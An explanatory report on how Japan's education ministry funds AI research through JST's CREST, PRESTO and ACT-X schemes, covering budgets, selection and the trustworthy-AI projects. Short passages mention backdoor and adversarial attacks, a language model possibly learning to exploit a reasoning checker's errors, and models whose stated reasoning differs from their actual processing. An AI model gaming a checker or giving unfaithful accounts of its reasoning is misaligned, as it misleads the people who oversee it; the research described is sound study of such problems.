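# How Japan's education and science ministry funds AI research through JST: CREST, PRESTO, ACT-X and Moonshot Goal 3

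## How does MEXT's money become an AI research project at JST?

Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology (MEXT) funds much of the AI research at the country's universities. A good deal of that money passes through the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a public body. MEXT sets the aims and supplies the budget, and JST calls for proposals, chooses among them and manages the resulting projects. The main grant schemes for AI are CREST for research teams, PRESTO ("Sakigake" in Japanese) for individual researchers and ACT-X for individuals early in their careers. JST also manages several goals of the Moonshot programme, a separate track of high-risk research aimed at 2050.

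Most Japanese academics fund their work another way, through grants known as kakenhi. Researchers propose any topic they like, and other specialists judge the proposals. Kakenhi had 247.9 billion yen in fiscal year (FY) 2026, which began in April 2026, according to MEXT's *科研費による知の基盤強化* (2026), a section of the ministry's latest budget request. It draws about 100,000 applications, of which roughly 27 percent succeed. The budget line that holds CREST, PRESTO and ACT-X came to 44.1 billion yen in the same year. In these programs, the government chooses the subject and researchers compete to work on it.

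### From strategic objective to grant

MEXT begins by writing strategic objectives, the research aims under which JST can then spend money, and announces a new set each year. According to MEXT's *令和8年度 戦略目標・研究開発目標について*, officials preparing the FY2026 set analysed publication trends, interviewed experts and considered how each candidate might benefit science, the economy and society. They chose six objectives and assigned them to JST or to AMED, the agency that funds medical research.

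Before JST can fund projects under an objective, it has to turn the objective into a research area, a themed group of projects with its own calls for proposals. It appoints a panel of advisers and a senior researcher, called the research supervisor, who leads the area. One objective can lead to more than one area. For instance, the FY2026 objective on extending time and space digitally led to a CREST area for teams under Yoichi Motomura and a PRESTO area for individual researchers under Yoshinobu Kawahara.

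JST calls for proposals in spring. In its notice to applicants, JST (2026) invited proposals in 12 CREST areas, 14 PRESTO areas and four ACT-X areas, with one more PRESTO area to be added later. Most of these areas have little to do with AI; they range from quantum materials to living tissue. The call covered areas that JST opened in FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026, so an area takes on new projects in three yearly rounds and then stops, while its existing projects continue to completion. The deadline was noon on 26 May for PRESTO and ACT-X, and noon on 2 June for CREST. JST warned that it would not consider any proposal that missed the deadline in e-Rad, the government's online application system, whatever the reason.

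The supervisor and advisers read the written proposals and interview a shortlist, then the supervisor picks the projects with the advisers' advice. JST (2016) reported that a PRESTO area took only about ten projects per call on average.

JST then signs a contract with the winner's university or institute, which receives the money on the researcher's behalf. In a 2025 joint call with the US National Science Foundation (NSF), for example, JST pays the direct cost of the research, plus up to 30 percent of that amount for the institution's overheads.

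The supervisor approves each project's research plan and can adjust both plan and budget as results come in, and so has much more power than a referee who only scores proposals. The supervisor and advisers also review each CREST team about halfway through the project and again at the end. Between reviews, the researchers in an area meet regularly. *AIPネットワークラボ 若手の躍動と連携で新しい発想を生む* (荒舩, 2017), a feature in JST's magazine, described each area as a kind of networked research institute built around its supervisor, with closed progress meetings and public symposia.

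Some projects can get more money after a review. In 2016 JST launched ACT-I, a scheme for informatics researchers under 35 that was the forerunner of ACT-X. Under the terms in JST (2016), each call would fund up to 30 projects for 16 months, normally with 3 million yen each. After a progress evaluation, about a third of them could apply for up to 10 million yen a year for up to two more years.

### The three schemes compared

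ACT-X still works a little like that, with an optional extra year. The figures below cover the AI-related areas and come from *Science for AI／Science of AI の推進について*, a discussion paper that MEXT prepared for an expert committee in June 2026.

| Scheme | Who it funds | Length | Money per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREST | Teams | 5.5 years | 150 to 500 million yen in total |
| PRESTO | Individuals | 3.5 years | About 40 million yen in total |
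| ACT-X | Early-career individuals | 2.5 years, with a possible extra year | Several million yen, plus up to 10 million in the extra year |

The half-years fit the calendar because a project that starts in autumn, after a spring call and summer interviews, ends in March with the Japanese fiscal year. A CREST grant averages between 27 and 91 million yen a year for the whole team, and a PRESTO grant about 11 million for one person. The 2025 call with the NSF treated about 110 million yen and US$750,000 as the same level of funding. At that rate, a CREST project costs between 1 and 3.4 million dollars in total, and a PRESTO project about 270,000. These sums are comfortable for university research in mathematics or software, but they would cover little of the cost of training a large AI model.

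ACT-X also covers more fields than ACT-I, the scheme it grew from. JST's *ACT-X* page lists a single ACT-I area, "Information and Future", which ran from 2016 to 2021. The ACT-X areas that began in 2019 included one on life and chemistry and another on mathematics and information.

### The AIP Network Laboratory

JST manages its AI-related areas together under the name AIP Network Laboratory. The laboratory has no building and no laboratory staff of its own, and its researchers stay at their own universities and institutes.

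The arrangement dates from 2016, when the Japanese government set up a Strategic Council for AI Technology to coordinate five national research agencies under three ministries. According to JST, MEXT's contribution was the AIP (Advanced Integrated Intelligence Platform) Project, which covers AI, big data, networked devices and cybersecurity. The project consists of JST's network laboratory and the AIP Center, a conventional research centre at RIKEN, Japan's large national research institute. The AIP Center opened in 2016. MEXT's July 2026 policy paper, *今後の情報科学技術分野の取組方針について*, reports that the centre had 46 teams and units and 683 people as of December 2025.

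At the launch, JST promised to manage the areas under a single administration, from choosing themes through to the research, and to exchange results and researchers with RIKEN. The laboratory started with eight areas, several of which came from objectives that MEXT had set in 2013 and 2014, so it was as much a regrouping of existing work as a new programme.

Its first head was Setsuo Arikawa, a former president of Kyushu University. According to JST, Katsumi Emura, then chief technology officer of the electronics company NEC, took over in June 2018. He was still in the post in March 2025. MEXT's June 2026 chart of the laboratory shows the position without a name.

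In the 2017 feature, Arikawa explained the value of joint management mostly in terms of young researchers. A CREST team can have dozens of members, and its junior researchers learn a great deal from working on part of someone else's plan, but Arikawa worried that they also get used to doing as they are told. The AIP Challenge was meant to remedy this. Young members of CREST teams propose topics of their own that would still help the team's research, and the laboratory gives the best of them money to pursue those topics themselves. JST's *2024年度AIPチャレンジ成果報告会 開催報告* records a two-day residential meeting in March 2025 at which 44 of these researchers presented results to supervisors and advisers from across the laboratory, and five won awards.

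In April 2019 the laboratory added AIP Acceleration Research, follow-on funding meant to develop promising results further. JST's list of grant numbers, *AIPの課題一覧（グラントNo）*, shows seven such projects starting in 2025, on subjects including automated driving, regenerated heart muscle and software that repairs its own bugs.

The laboratory also gives foreign agencies a single counterpart for a field that would otherwise be scattered across many areas. It opened a joint AI call with the German and French research funders, DFG and ANR, in 2019, and JST announced nine three-country projects in October 2020 after the pandemic delayed the selection. It has held symposia with the NSF and the French institute DATAIA, and by early 2024 it had held at least four workshops with ERCIM, a European consortium of informatics and mathematics institutes. In 2026, two of the laboratory's CREST areas accepted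 joint proposals from Japanese and French groups. The 2025 call with the NSF covered future wireless networks, with machine learning as one topic among many.

Arikawa expected researchers from separate areas to give one another new ideas once they were brought together. That may well have happened, but JST's public record mainly covers meetings, calls and grants, so it is hard to tell how much collaboration would have happened anyway. The laboratory also keeps an online directory, JST's *Technology, Application and Research Areas*, which in October 2023 listed 696 researchers in 433 projects since April 2022. Under the directory's terms of use, JST will not broker partnerships through the site beyond its normal support services.

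MEXT, not the laboratory, writes the strategic objectives. The laboratory also has no say over the RIKEN centre, which has its own director and budget. It is not a safety institute and does not develop national AI models. MEXT separately funds the National Institute of Informatics to research the transparency and reliability of generative AI, with 0.8 billion yen in the ordinary FY2026 budget and 4.7 billion yen in the FY2025 supplementary budget, according to MEXT's *令和８年度当初予算案・令和７年度補正予算（情報科学技術関連）について* (2026).

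### The money and the projects

The AIP Project has a budget of 12.2 billion yen for FY2026, up from 11.2 billion the year before. MEXT puts JST's share at 9.44 billion yen, up from 8.44 billion, and RIKEN's at 2.7 billion, down from 2.8 billion, so all of the growth goes to JST. The project's budget is about 0.2 percent of the 5.88 trillion yen general budget shown in MEXT's *令和９年度概算要求のポイント* (2026).

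The AIP amounts are MEXT's estimates of how much of its large operating grants to JST and RIKEN goes to this work. They differ slightly between ministry documents. By August, RIKEN's FY2026 figure had become 2.8 billion, probably because of rounding, since 12.2 billion minus 9.44 billion is about 2.76 billion.

In April 2026 the laboratory had 17 areas. MEXT's project counts for these areas add up to 64 CREST projects, 134 PRESTO projects and 141 ACT-X projects, or 339 altogether. Most of the projects fund individual researchers, through PRESTO and ACT-X, but most of the money goes to CREST. At the ministry's rates, the 64 CREST projects are worth between 9.6 and 32 billion yen over their lifetimes, and the 134 PRESTO projects about 5.4 billion.

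Seven of the 64 CREST projects, or 11 percent, belong to the area on trustworthy AI systems under Akiko Aizawa of the National Institute of Informatics. That share will probably fall, because Aizawa's area was not open to proposals in 2026, while three other CREST areas in the laboratory were. PRESTO's trustworthy-AI area, which was part of the laboratory in FY2025, was no longer listed by April 2026. Some of the newer areas on how people and AI live and work together may fund related work, since an area's title is only a rough guide to its contents.

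The word "AI" needs the same caution, because a fair part of the 9.44 billion yen pays for science done with AI rather than research on AI itself. The largest CREST area in the laboratory, with 17 projects, uses data and AI to study biology. In ACT-X, 38 of the 141 projects come under "Life and Information". When researchers in the 2023 directory chose up to two fields of application for their work, 247 picked biotechnology, medicine and welfare, and 81 picked security and privacy.

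In the research section of its FY2027 budget request, published in August 2026, MEXT no longer gives the AIP Project its own line. It asks for 2.8 billion yen for the RIKEN centre, the same as before. JST's AI areas come under the wider line for strategic basic research, which would rise from 44.1 to 48.4 billion yen. The request doesn't state their share, so nobody outside the ministry can tell from it whether they would get more money.

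The large increase is for "AI for Science", the use of AI to speed up research in other fields. MEXT has requested 378.9 billion yen for it, up from 56.3 billion in the FY2026 budget. Of the requested amount, 142 billion would go to ARiSE, a programme that JST also manages. ARiSE would award between 500 million and 3 billion yen per project, usually over three years, so its smallest grants would match the largest CREST grants. MEXT's total request is 8.78 trillion yen, about 50% more than its FY2026 budget, and it is unlikely to get all of it.

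## What did the trustworthy-AI grants pay for, and what came of them?

"Trusted AI" was one of the five strategic objectives that MEXT gave JST for FY2020. Companies were already building deep learning into ordinary products, and its defects were well known. Akiko Aizawa, who supervises the CREST area under this objective, listed them for applicants in *CREST「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」研究総括説明* (相澤, 2022). The systems gave poor explanations of their outputs, absorbed biases from their data and broke down in unfamiliar conditions. Software engineers had no method for assuring the quality of products that contained deep learning. Some also worried that people would use AI to forge data.

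MEXT set three aims: to develop new AI techniques that overcome the limits of current ones, to ensure that AI systems are reliable and safe, and to keep data reliable and help people make decisions and reach agreement. The third aim is very broad, which helps explain how one objective came to cover both deepfakes and music recommendation.

JST opened two research areas. Aizawa's CREST area, "Core technologies for trusted quality AI systems", runs from October 2020 to March 2028. Hiroki Arimura of Hokkaido University supervised the PRESTO area, "The fundamental technologies for trustworthy AI", whose projects began between 2020 and 2022. The University of Aizu's project page, *持続可能な高効率AIの実現*, lists one of the last projects as running from October 2022 to March 2026, which is consistent with the area's absence from MEXT's April 2026 list.

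The CREST figures come from Aizawa's self-assessment, *「信頼される AI システムを支える基盤技術」研究領域中間評価用資料* (相澤, 2025). JST received 128 applications over three calls, interviewed 31 applicants and funded 12 projects, or 9 percent of applications. The cap was 300 million yen per project, excluding overheads, but eight projects have exceeded it, presumably because Aizawa obtained 111 million yen in extra funding through mid-year requests over four years. Funding totals 3.73 billion yen, or about 25 million dollars at the exchange rate implied by JST's call with the NSF.

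| Leader | Start | Subject | Million yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayuki Ito | 2020 | Software agents that support online discussion | 387 |
| Kentaro Inui | 2020 | AI that explains its judgements in language | 304 |
| Isao Echizen | 2020 | Detecting and countering fake media | 321 |
| Masataka Goto | 2020 | Music recommendation that users can explore and adjust | 307 |
| Kensaku Mori | 2020 | Medical robots that show their uncertainty | 302 |
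| Hisashi Kashima | 2021 | Problem-solving by crowds of people together with AI | 288 |
| Shinya Takamaeda | 2021 | Machine learning spread over many devices | 310 |
| Ichiro Takeuchi | 2021 | Statistical tests for what AI finds in data | 307 |
| Seiji Yamada | 2021 | Correcting people's over- and under-trust in AI | 308 |
| Atsushi Shimada | 2022 | Analysis of students' learning data | 298 |
| Shohei Shimizu | 2022 | Inferring cause and effect from data | 296 |
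| Mahito Sugiyama | 2022 | Connecting machine learning to symbolic reasoning | 298 |

Arimura's briefing for PRESTO applicants, *さきがけ「信頼されるAIの基盤技術」研究総括説明* (有村, 2022), describes a plan to fund about ten projects in each of three calls. With grants of up to 40 million yen, the total would be about 1.2 billion yen at most. Twenty researchers had grants by April 2022. According to JST, 11 of the 74 applicants in the 2020 call succeeded. The success rate was 14.9 percent, compared with 8.6 percent across all PRESTO areas in that call.

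### Trust and trustworthiness

Aizawa's area treats trustworthiness as a property of the AI system that can be supported by evidence, such as a low error rate in realistic tests. Trust is the user's judgement, and people often trust things without such evidence. A doctor may ignore an accurate diagnostic tool, or defer to a bad one because its answers sound confident. Making the tool more accurate doesn't necessarily solve either problem.

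The teams took some time to agree on this. JST had asked every applicant to define trustworthiness and say how to measure it, and several gave engineering definitions. Takamaeda's team, for example, defined it as privacy, fair access to the benefits, adaptation to changing conditions and low energy use. All four are requirements for the system and don't involve a user's state of mind.

In November 2023 the area's advisers complained that some projects had not explained what they meant by trusted AI. Aizawa arranged group discussions at the two area meetings in 2024. At the first, she reports, some teams talked only about how AI should perform, and people in the groups were discussing different things. Aizawa then used a scheme from Fukushima, a fellow at JST's in-house think tank, that separates the person who trusts from what they trust. Many teams found it easy to accept, and those that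 had aimed only at quality assurance began to change their goals.

The vocabulary probably made the confusion worse, because the Japanese word 信頼性 (*shinraisei*) can mean trustworthiness but is also the standard engineering term for reliability. The confusion also has a practical cause. Aizawa notes that when AI becomes part of public infrastructure, whether people trust it sometimes depends mainly on the system's quality.

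### Testing a pattern that the model picked out

Ichiro Takeuchi's team at Nagoya University works on the trustworthiness of AI, specifically on how to tell whether a pattern that AI finds in data is real. Scientists increasingly use AI to search for such patterns, for example a region of a brain scan that looks abnormal.

The usual check is a p-value, the probability that pure noise would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one found. By convention, a result passes if its p-value is below 5 percent. But the calculation assumes that the researcher chose the pattern before looking at the data. A model selects a pattern because it stands out in the data, so a strong result is much less surprising, even if the data are pure noise.

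Suppose a model selects the strongest of ten independent patterns, all of them noise. Each pattern has a 95 percent chance of failing the test, so the chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. The selected pattern therefore passes about 40 percent of the time, eight times the intended 5 percent.

One old remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of patterns, which here gives 0.5 percent. This works for ten patterns, but an image model can pick out any of an enormous number of regions, and hardly any real finding would pass a threshold divided by that number.

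Takeuchi's team uses selective inference, which corrects the p-value for how the model selected the pattern. The analyst works out what other data would have led the model to select the same pattern, and calculates the p-value within that set of cases only.

If the strongest of the ten patterns in the example scores 2.0 standard deviations and the next scores 1.7, an ordinary one-sided test gives the strongest a p-value of 0.023, which passes. But given the other nine scores, the model would have selected this pattern only if it scored above 1.7, which noise does with probability 0.045. The corrected p-value is 0.023 divided by 0.045, or about 0.51. A noise pattern that scores above 1.7 will reach 2.0 about half the time, so the result is unremarkable. If the strongest pattern had scored 3.5, its corrected p-value would be about 0.005, and it would pass easily.

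With this correction, noise again passes 5 percent of the time, however many patterns the model searched. But the test becomes less sensitive, so a real effect that scored 2.0 against a runner-up at 1.7 would fail too.

Working out which other data would have led to the same selection is easy when the selection is the largest of ten numbers, but very hard when a deep neural network makes it through millions of arithmetic steps. Takeuchi's team built software for this, modelled on automatic differentiation, the technique machine-learning programs use to calculate gradients one operation at a time. According to Aizawa, the software made the tests possible for transformers and diffusion models, the designs behind most current language and image generators.

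T. Shiraishi and colleagues presented one application, a test for attention maps in vision transformers, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. These networks cut an image into patches and calculate how much weight to give each one. An attention map shows the weights as a picture, and people often read the bright areas as the evidence for the network's answer. But a bright area on a medical scan could be caused by noise. The test gives the area a p-value that accounts for how the network selected it.

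Aizawa writes that no other statistical test for deep learning models has a theoretical guarantee for a finite sample, meaning the amount of data at hand. The result is substantial but narrow, because a low p-value is evidence that the highlighted region differs from noise, and the network's diagnosis could still be wrong. Selective inference also usually assumes that the noise follows a bell curve of known width, which may not be true of real scans. The team is also working with pathologists to test AI diagnosis of malignant lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

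### Results from other CREST teams

Seiji Yamada's team at the National Institute of Informatics studies when people trust AI too much or too little. If an AI tool reads a certain kind of chest X-ray correctly 70 percent of the time and a doctor 85 percent, a doctor who keeps deferring to the tool is over-trusting it. If the percentages were reversed, a doctor who kept overruling the tool would be under-trusting it. Yamada's system tries to detect either problem and then shows a "calibration cue", a prompt to reconsider that leaves the decision with the person. The team has written equations for over-trust and for reliance, and has tried cues in video and virtual reality. By February 2025 the team had a nearly complete prototype for chest X-rays that could run a simple demonstration, but it was still some way from showing that doctors make better diagnoses with the system.

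Takayuki Ito's team at Kyoto University builds software agents that join online discussions and help participants reach agreement. The team kept its discussion platform running in Afghanistan when US forces left Kabul in August 2021, hid users' names for their safety and passed what they wrote to the UN agency for human settlements. It later ran four experiments in Afghanistan and Indonesia, with between 20 and 200 people each. In a case study based on questionnaires, prejudice between ethnic groups and anxiety about the other group fell when an agent facilitated the discussion and rose when none did. This is the most striking social result in the area, but it comes from small experiments in unusual conditions. Reviewers who assessed the five oldest projects in October 2023 asked Ito to make clear what counts as a better agreement and how to measure it objectively, according to JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIシステムを支える基盤技術」中間評価（課題評価）結果*.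 AGREEBIT, a company Ito co-founded, provides the platform to local governments, schools and businesses.

Kentaro Inui's team at Tohoku University set out to build AI that could explain its judgements in words, as people do. When large language models arrived, the team also began studying how they store facts, what individual blocks of the network do, and whether the reasoning requested in a prompt matches the reasoning the model uses. If the two differ, the model's written explanation can't be relied on to show how it reached its answer. The team is also connecting neural networks to a program that proves statements in formal logic. In its online experiments on misinformation, more people than expected avoided fact-checks of false claims they believed. JST's reviewers praised the research but found the work on explainable AI poorly connected to the work on communication. They also told Inui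 to pay attention to AI safety.

Isao Echizen's team, also at the National Institute of Informatics, both generates and detects convincing fake video, audio and text, since a detector needs realistic fakes to learn from. Its program SYNTHETIQ VISION detects fake images of faces. Companies pay to license it, and JST calls the resulting service the first commercial one of its kind in Japan. This is probably the clearest practical success among the 12 projects. However, neither JST's review nor Aizawa's assessment gives an error rate, and such detectors can lose accuracy as image generators improve.

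### Two PRESTO projects

JST's *研究領域「信頼されるAIの基盤技術」事後評価（課題評価）結果* gives final evaluations of the 11 PRESTO projects that began in 2020. It followed a review meeting in December 2023, and all 11 evaluations are favorable. Arimura and the area's advisers, who had guided the projects, evaluated them without outside reviewers.

Satoshi Hara of Osaka University worked on explaining a model's decisions with examples. One way to explain why a model classified a picture as it did is to show the user the training pictures most relevant to that decision, which requires a measure of relevance. Hara found that a good measure was the cosine of the angle between two examples' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An example's gradient is the direction in which learning from it would change the model's internal settings, and the model treats two examples alike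 if their gradients point in nearly the same direction.

The other half of the project dealt with correcting a model after a user finds a fault. Decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, can change greatly when their training data changes slightly, so fixing one part may disrupt the rest of the tree. Hara developed a method that keeps the trees more stable when they are retrained.

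Satoshi Nishida of the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology used brain scans to study trust in AI. About 60 people judged the attractiveness of AI-generated images inside an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through blood flow. They showed a bias against AI images, and Nishida linked the bias to particular brain responses. An experiment of similar size examined why some people feel more anxious about AI than others. JST calls the work groundbreaking, but the image ratings measure trust only indirectly, because finding a picture less attractive is different from refusing to rely on a machine's advice.

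### The 2025 verdict on CREST

In 2025 JST published an interim evaluation of the whole CREST area, *CREST｢信頼される AIシステムを支える基盤技術｣研究領域中間評価報告書*. It reports that the 12 teams produced 530 refereed international papers, won 128 awards and filed six patent applications, and it rates the area 優れている ("excellent"). Nearly every team had released software or data.

The evaluators' two main complaints were that the teams did not collaborate enough, which the report attributes partly to the pandemic, and that some teams still assumed AI becomes trustworthy once people have more confidence in its quality. The evaluators also asked the area to tell the public exactly what its methods can guarantee, and under what conditions.

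Aizawa acknowledges in the self-assessment that events had far outpaced the original plan. JST chose the last teams in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of that year. Aizawa asked the teams to check their plans every year against the latest developments. Ito's team used the new language models in its project, Inui's began to study their internal workings, and Kashima's paired them with human problem-solvers. Even so, Aizawa writes that the public debate over trusted AI had grown far beyond what the area could match, and that Japan does not lead the world in AI.

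The search for foreign partners went badly. Eight Japanese-French teams applied in 2021 and 2022, and JST funded none of them. The 2022 results notice from the French research funder, ANR (2022), lists no winners on trusted AI. From June 2023 the area looked for a way to work with the NSF, and in 2024 two of its researchers went to an event for American AI institutes at Carnegie Mellon University, but they found no suitable partner. By 2025 Aizawa was considering CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, as a possible partner.

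The five CREST projects from 2020 reached the end of their terms in March 2026. Their final evaluations were still to come when Aizawa wrote. These should be a better test than the interim evaluations, especially for the projects on Ito's agents and Mori's surgical robots, where reviewers had asked for firmer evidence on trustworthiness.

### Which AI safety topics the projects cover

The 12 CREST projects cover a fair amount of what people meant by AI safety in 2020. Inui, Sugiyama and Shimizu work on making models and their conclusions easier to understand. Takamaeda's team studies privacy, fairness, changing conditions and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants hidden behaviour in a model during training. Echizen deals with deliberate misuse. Yamada and Mori work on how people decide when to rely on a fallible machine, which is a large part of human oversight.

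None of the 12 is mainly about whether a highly capable AI system would pursue goals its developers did not intend or deceive its testers. Nor is any mainly about controlling autonomous agents or testing whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Inui's research on the internal workings of language models could help detect deception, since it compares a model's stated reasoning with its actual processing. Ito's agents act on people's behalf, but the experiments test whether they help a group agree, not how to stop an agent that misbehaves.

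One of the small PRESTO grants came closer to that kind of guarantee. Masaaki Nishino of the telecoms company NTT studied models with a separate checker that blocks any output breaking a stated rule, and proved that adding the checker does not worsen the theoretical upper limit on the model's errors on new data. The method only works if someone can write the rule down, which may be possible for some dangerous manoeuvres by a self-driving car but is much harder for something like deception.

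## What AI research do the newer CREST, PRESTO and ACT-X areas fund?

MEXT set two strategic objectives on AI for FY2025. One is to create a safe and comfortable society in which people and AI live and work together, which partly overlaps with the 2020 objective on trusted AI. The other is to develop intelligent systems, mostly robots, that can cope with real environments. JST opened a CREST area and a PRESTO area under each objective.

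| Supervisor | Subject | Scheme | Applications | Interviews | Projects chosen in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiyoshi Izumi | People and AI | CREST | 79 | 13 | 6 |
| Naomi Yamashita | People and AI | PRESTO | 103 | 17 | 10 |
| Tetsuya Ogata | AI in the physical world | CREST | 62 | 12 | 5 |
| Tatsuya Harada | AI in the physical world | PRESTO | 96 | 22 | 10 |

These figures come from JST's *2025年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（CREST） 新規採択課題・総括総評* (2025) and *2025年度 戦略的創造研究推進事業（さきがけ） 新規採択課題・総括総評* (2025), in which the CREST and PRESTO supervisors comment on the year's selection. By April 2026 MEXT counted nine projects in each of the two PRESTO areas, one fewer than JST had chosen. The success rates are close to that year's averages of 7.3 percent for CREST and 9.7 percent for PRESTO, according to JST's *戦略的創造研究推進事業における2025年度新規研究課題の決定について* (2025). All four areas took applications again in spring 2026,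 so these projects are only the first intake.

### People and AI living and working together

Izumi, of the University of Tokyo, wrote that the risks of AI and the difficulty of controlling it were becoming apparent. The area is meant to develop technology for people who work with AI, for AI systems that work with one another, and for groups of several people and several AI systems. Applicants proposed work on AI agents, language models, codes of conduct for AI and public acceptance of it, and many teams included sociologists, psychologists, economists or philosophers. Izumi preferred teams that had considered how society would change once people started using their technology, and how the technology should develop after that.

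JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* describes the six winning projects. Tetsunari Inamura's team is building a "self-mirroring twin", an agent that resembles its user and is meant to help with rehabilitation and building healthier habits. Taro Maeda's team wants people and AI to understand each other through body language. Itsuki Noda's team simulates local communities to help them plan transport and prepare for disasters.

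Kazutoshi Sasahara's project, which deals with fake news, is the most concerned with misuse. One of its members is Isao Echizen, whose earlier CREST team built the commercial detector of fake faces. Sasahara's team plans an AI system that estimates how ready a person is to trust and adjusts that readiness. This could be useful if it makes people warier of false stories, but it would do harm if it simply made them more trusting.

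Kazunori Terada's project has a similar difficulty. The team wants AI to infer what people think and feel, look for an outcome that satisfies everyone involved, and send signals that encourage people to change their behaviour. It will test this in games, customer support and medical decisions that doctors and patients make together. Such a system could also manipulate people. The team says the signals will protect users' mental health and autonomy, and it plans a formal framework to guarantee that the system is reliable and safe. This may be the most difficult part of the project, because autonomy is much harder to guarantee formally than an error rate.

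Yamashita, of Kyoto University, asked technical applicants to consider the ethical and social side of their work, and applicants from the humanities to produce theories or measures that engineers could use. Four of the ten PRESTO projects involve evaluating AI or explaining its behaviour. Ueda, a medical researcher at Osaka Metropolitan University, studies bias in language models used in medicine. Shirado, at Carnegie Mellon University, is developing language-model agents that connect knowledge scattered among many people, and ways to evaluate those agents. Nishiyama, at the University of Tokyo, is building a platform for developing and evaluating AI that adapts to individual users, using synthetic records of people's behaviour. Nishikawa, at Osaka University, works on how to explain who or what caused an accident when human drivers and AI share the road. Other projects deal with care for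 lonely people and communities in virtual worlds.

### Checking a language model with formal linguistics

Daisuke Bekki of Ochanomizu University leads the CREST project that comes closest to alignment research. Bekki's *The Nexus of Human-LLM Interaction* starts from the claims that nobody can demonstrate, even in principle, that a language model's reasoning is valid, and that developers have little control over a model except through its training and its input. The first claim is a fair description of reasoning in ordinary prose, which is what the project deals with. It is too strong for reasoning written in a formal language, which software can check, as in a computer-checked mathematical proof.

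The team pairs the language model with a "linguistic pipeline" that parses each sentence with a formal grammar and translates it into a logical formula. A theorem prover then checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Each step leaves a record that a linguist can read and correct.

Suppose a contract requires every supplier that delivers late to pay a penalty, and a language model's output says that Acme, which delivered on time, owes nothing. The prover would reject this plausible conclusion because the clause covers only late suppliers, and Acme might owe money for another reason, such as faulty goods. If Acme had delivered late, the prover would accept that it owes the penalty only if a premise stated that Acme is a supplier. A human reader would assume this without noticing. Formal systems have often handled ordinary text poorly because so much of it depends on unstated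 facts.

The team will use the pipeline to check a model's answers and to train the model by rewarding reasoning that passes the check. This would give linguists who understand the pipeline some influence over a language model whose inner workings they can't read. As with any automatic reward, the model may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes, for example by writing sentences that the pipeline parses wrongly. The check can show that a conclusion follows from a text, but the text may be false, and the model may have reached its conclusion in some other way.

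The team is building a benchmark called "Turing Test 2.0" to find out how far each approach can go. It will test linguistic abilities that people have and current language models lack, though models may gain many of these abilities before the project ends in March 2031. The planned applications are fact-checking, contract review and patent examination, which all depend on determining exactly what follows from a text.

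### AI in the physical world

Ogata, of Waseda University, and Harada, of the University of Tokyo, supervise the areas on what the Japanese government calls "physical AI". JST's *Fundamental Innovation for Real-World Intelligent Systems* sets Harada's area the goal of developing systems that perform a variety of tasks in real environments at least as well as people do. The main obstacles are limited computing power, too little training data, and surroundings that keep changing. Developers of language models could start with the text of the internet, but no comparable record exists for physical skills such as how hard to grip an egg.

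Ogata looked for proposals that identified a fundamental weakness in today's robot foundation models (large models trained to control robots across many tasks) and offered a way to fix it. Ho Anh-Van's team is working on touch and proximity sensors that suit robots of many shapes. Yoshihiro Tanaka's team wants robots to acquire advanced manual skills. Yukiyasu Domae's team is building a foundation model in which the robot's body does some of the processing, and Genki Kanda's team is developing a "living laboratory" in which AI can carry out drug research.

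The PRESTO projects are more varied. They include a model of how the brain produces inner thought, sensor networks in a robot's skin that survive violent movement, and work on coordinating large groups of robots. For the 2026 call, Harada asked applicants for definite plans to test their work on real machines, not only in simulation. Both supervisors include safety in their aims, though it does not appear in any of the 15 project titles.

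Koh Hosoda of Kyoto University leads RAISE, a CREST project on soft-bodied robots. In *Soft Robotics x AI*, Hosoda (2025) acknowledges that language models, imitation and training in simulation can now produce robot behaviour that used to be extremely difficult to program, but says these methods need extremely large amounts of computing, electricity and data. Animals learn to move with far less, and Hosoda thinks this is partly because their bodies are soft.

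A soft body can make a robot easier to control. To pick up an egg, for example, a robot with rigid metal fingers has to measure the egg's shape, work out where to touch it and control the force precisely, because a small error will break the shell. Soft fingers bend around the egg and spread the pressure, so a rough command to close is enough. The soft material replaces some of the computation the robot would otherwise need, which researchers call morphological computation. The robot's AI then has less to learn and may need less data.

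However, a soft finger is hard to simulate accurately because it can bend in countless ways, and many robots now practise in simulation because it is easier than practising in the real world. RAISE therefore has to show that softness simplifies a robot's task enough to outweigh the disadvantage of real-world practice. Hosoda also expects soft robots to be safer. This is plausible for collisions, since a soft arm does less damage when it hits someone, but softness would not stop a robot from choosing the wrong action. The project began in October 2025 and runs until the end of FY2030.

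### What ACT-X adds

Some ACT-X researchers are still doctoral students. The scheme's first area devoted to AI was "AI powered Research Innovation / Creation", supervised by Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo. JST's *Research Area/Projects* lists it as running from 2020 to 2025. "Trusted AI" was one of the six strategic objectives behind the area, but JST's *AI powered Research Innovation / Creation* describes its purpose as bringing AI into every academic field, including the humanities. Researchers used AI to study butterfly mimicry, geothermal heat and the law of telemedicine.

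One of the exceptions was Jingfeng Zhang of RIKEN, who worked on defences against adversarial attacks. In a typical attack, someone changes an image too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a model misclassify it. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. This can make the model good at resisting the attacks used in training without making it much better at resisting new ones. Zhang's method, NoiLIn, makes the model more robust by deliberately giving some of the training examples wrong labels.

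Zhang also worked on ensembles, in which several models process the same input. If an attack causes two of three models to err, a majority vote gives the wrong answer even though the third model was right. Zhang's "Synergy-of-Experts" method is designed to keep the accurate model from being outvoted. Two other methods protect image-cleaning software and a statistical test that compares two sets of data.

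In its final evaluation of the project, from the winter of 2023–24, JST praised Zhang's ideas and said the work had a large impact on society. It cited papers at leading conferences, which are better evidence for the quality of the ideas than for their social impact. Kuniyoshi and the area's advisers evaluated the projects without outside reviewers, and the PRESTO trustworthy-AI area also used none. Of the researchers who finished their basic term that year, 12 received the optional extra year of funding. Three researchers from the area also won PRESTO grants, which is the kind of progress JST wants from ACT-X.

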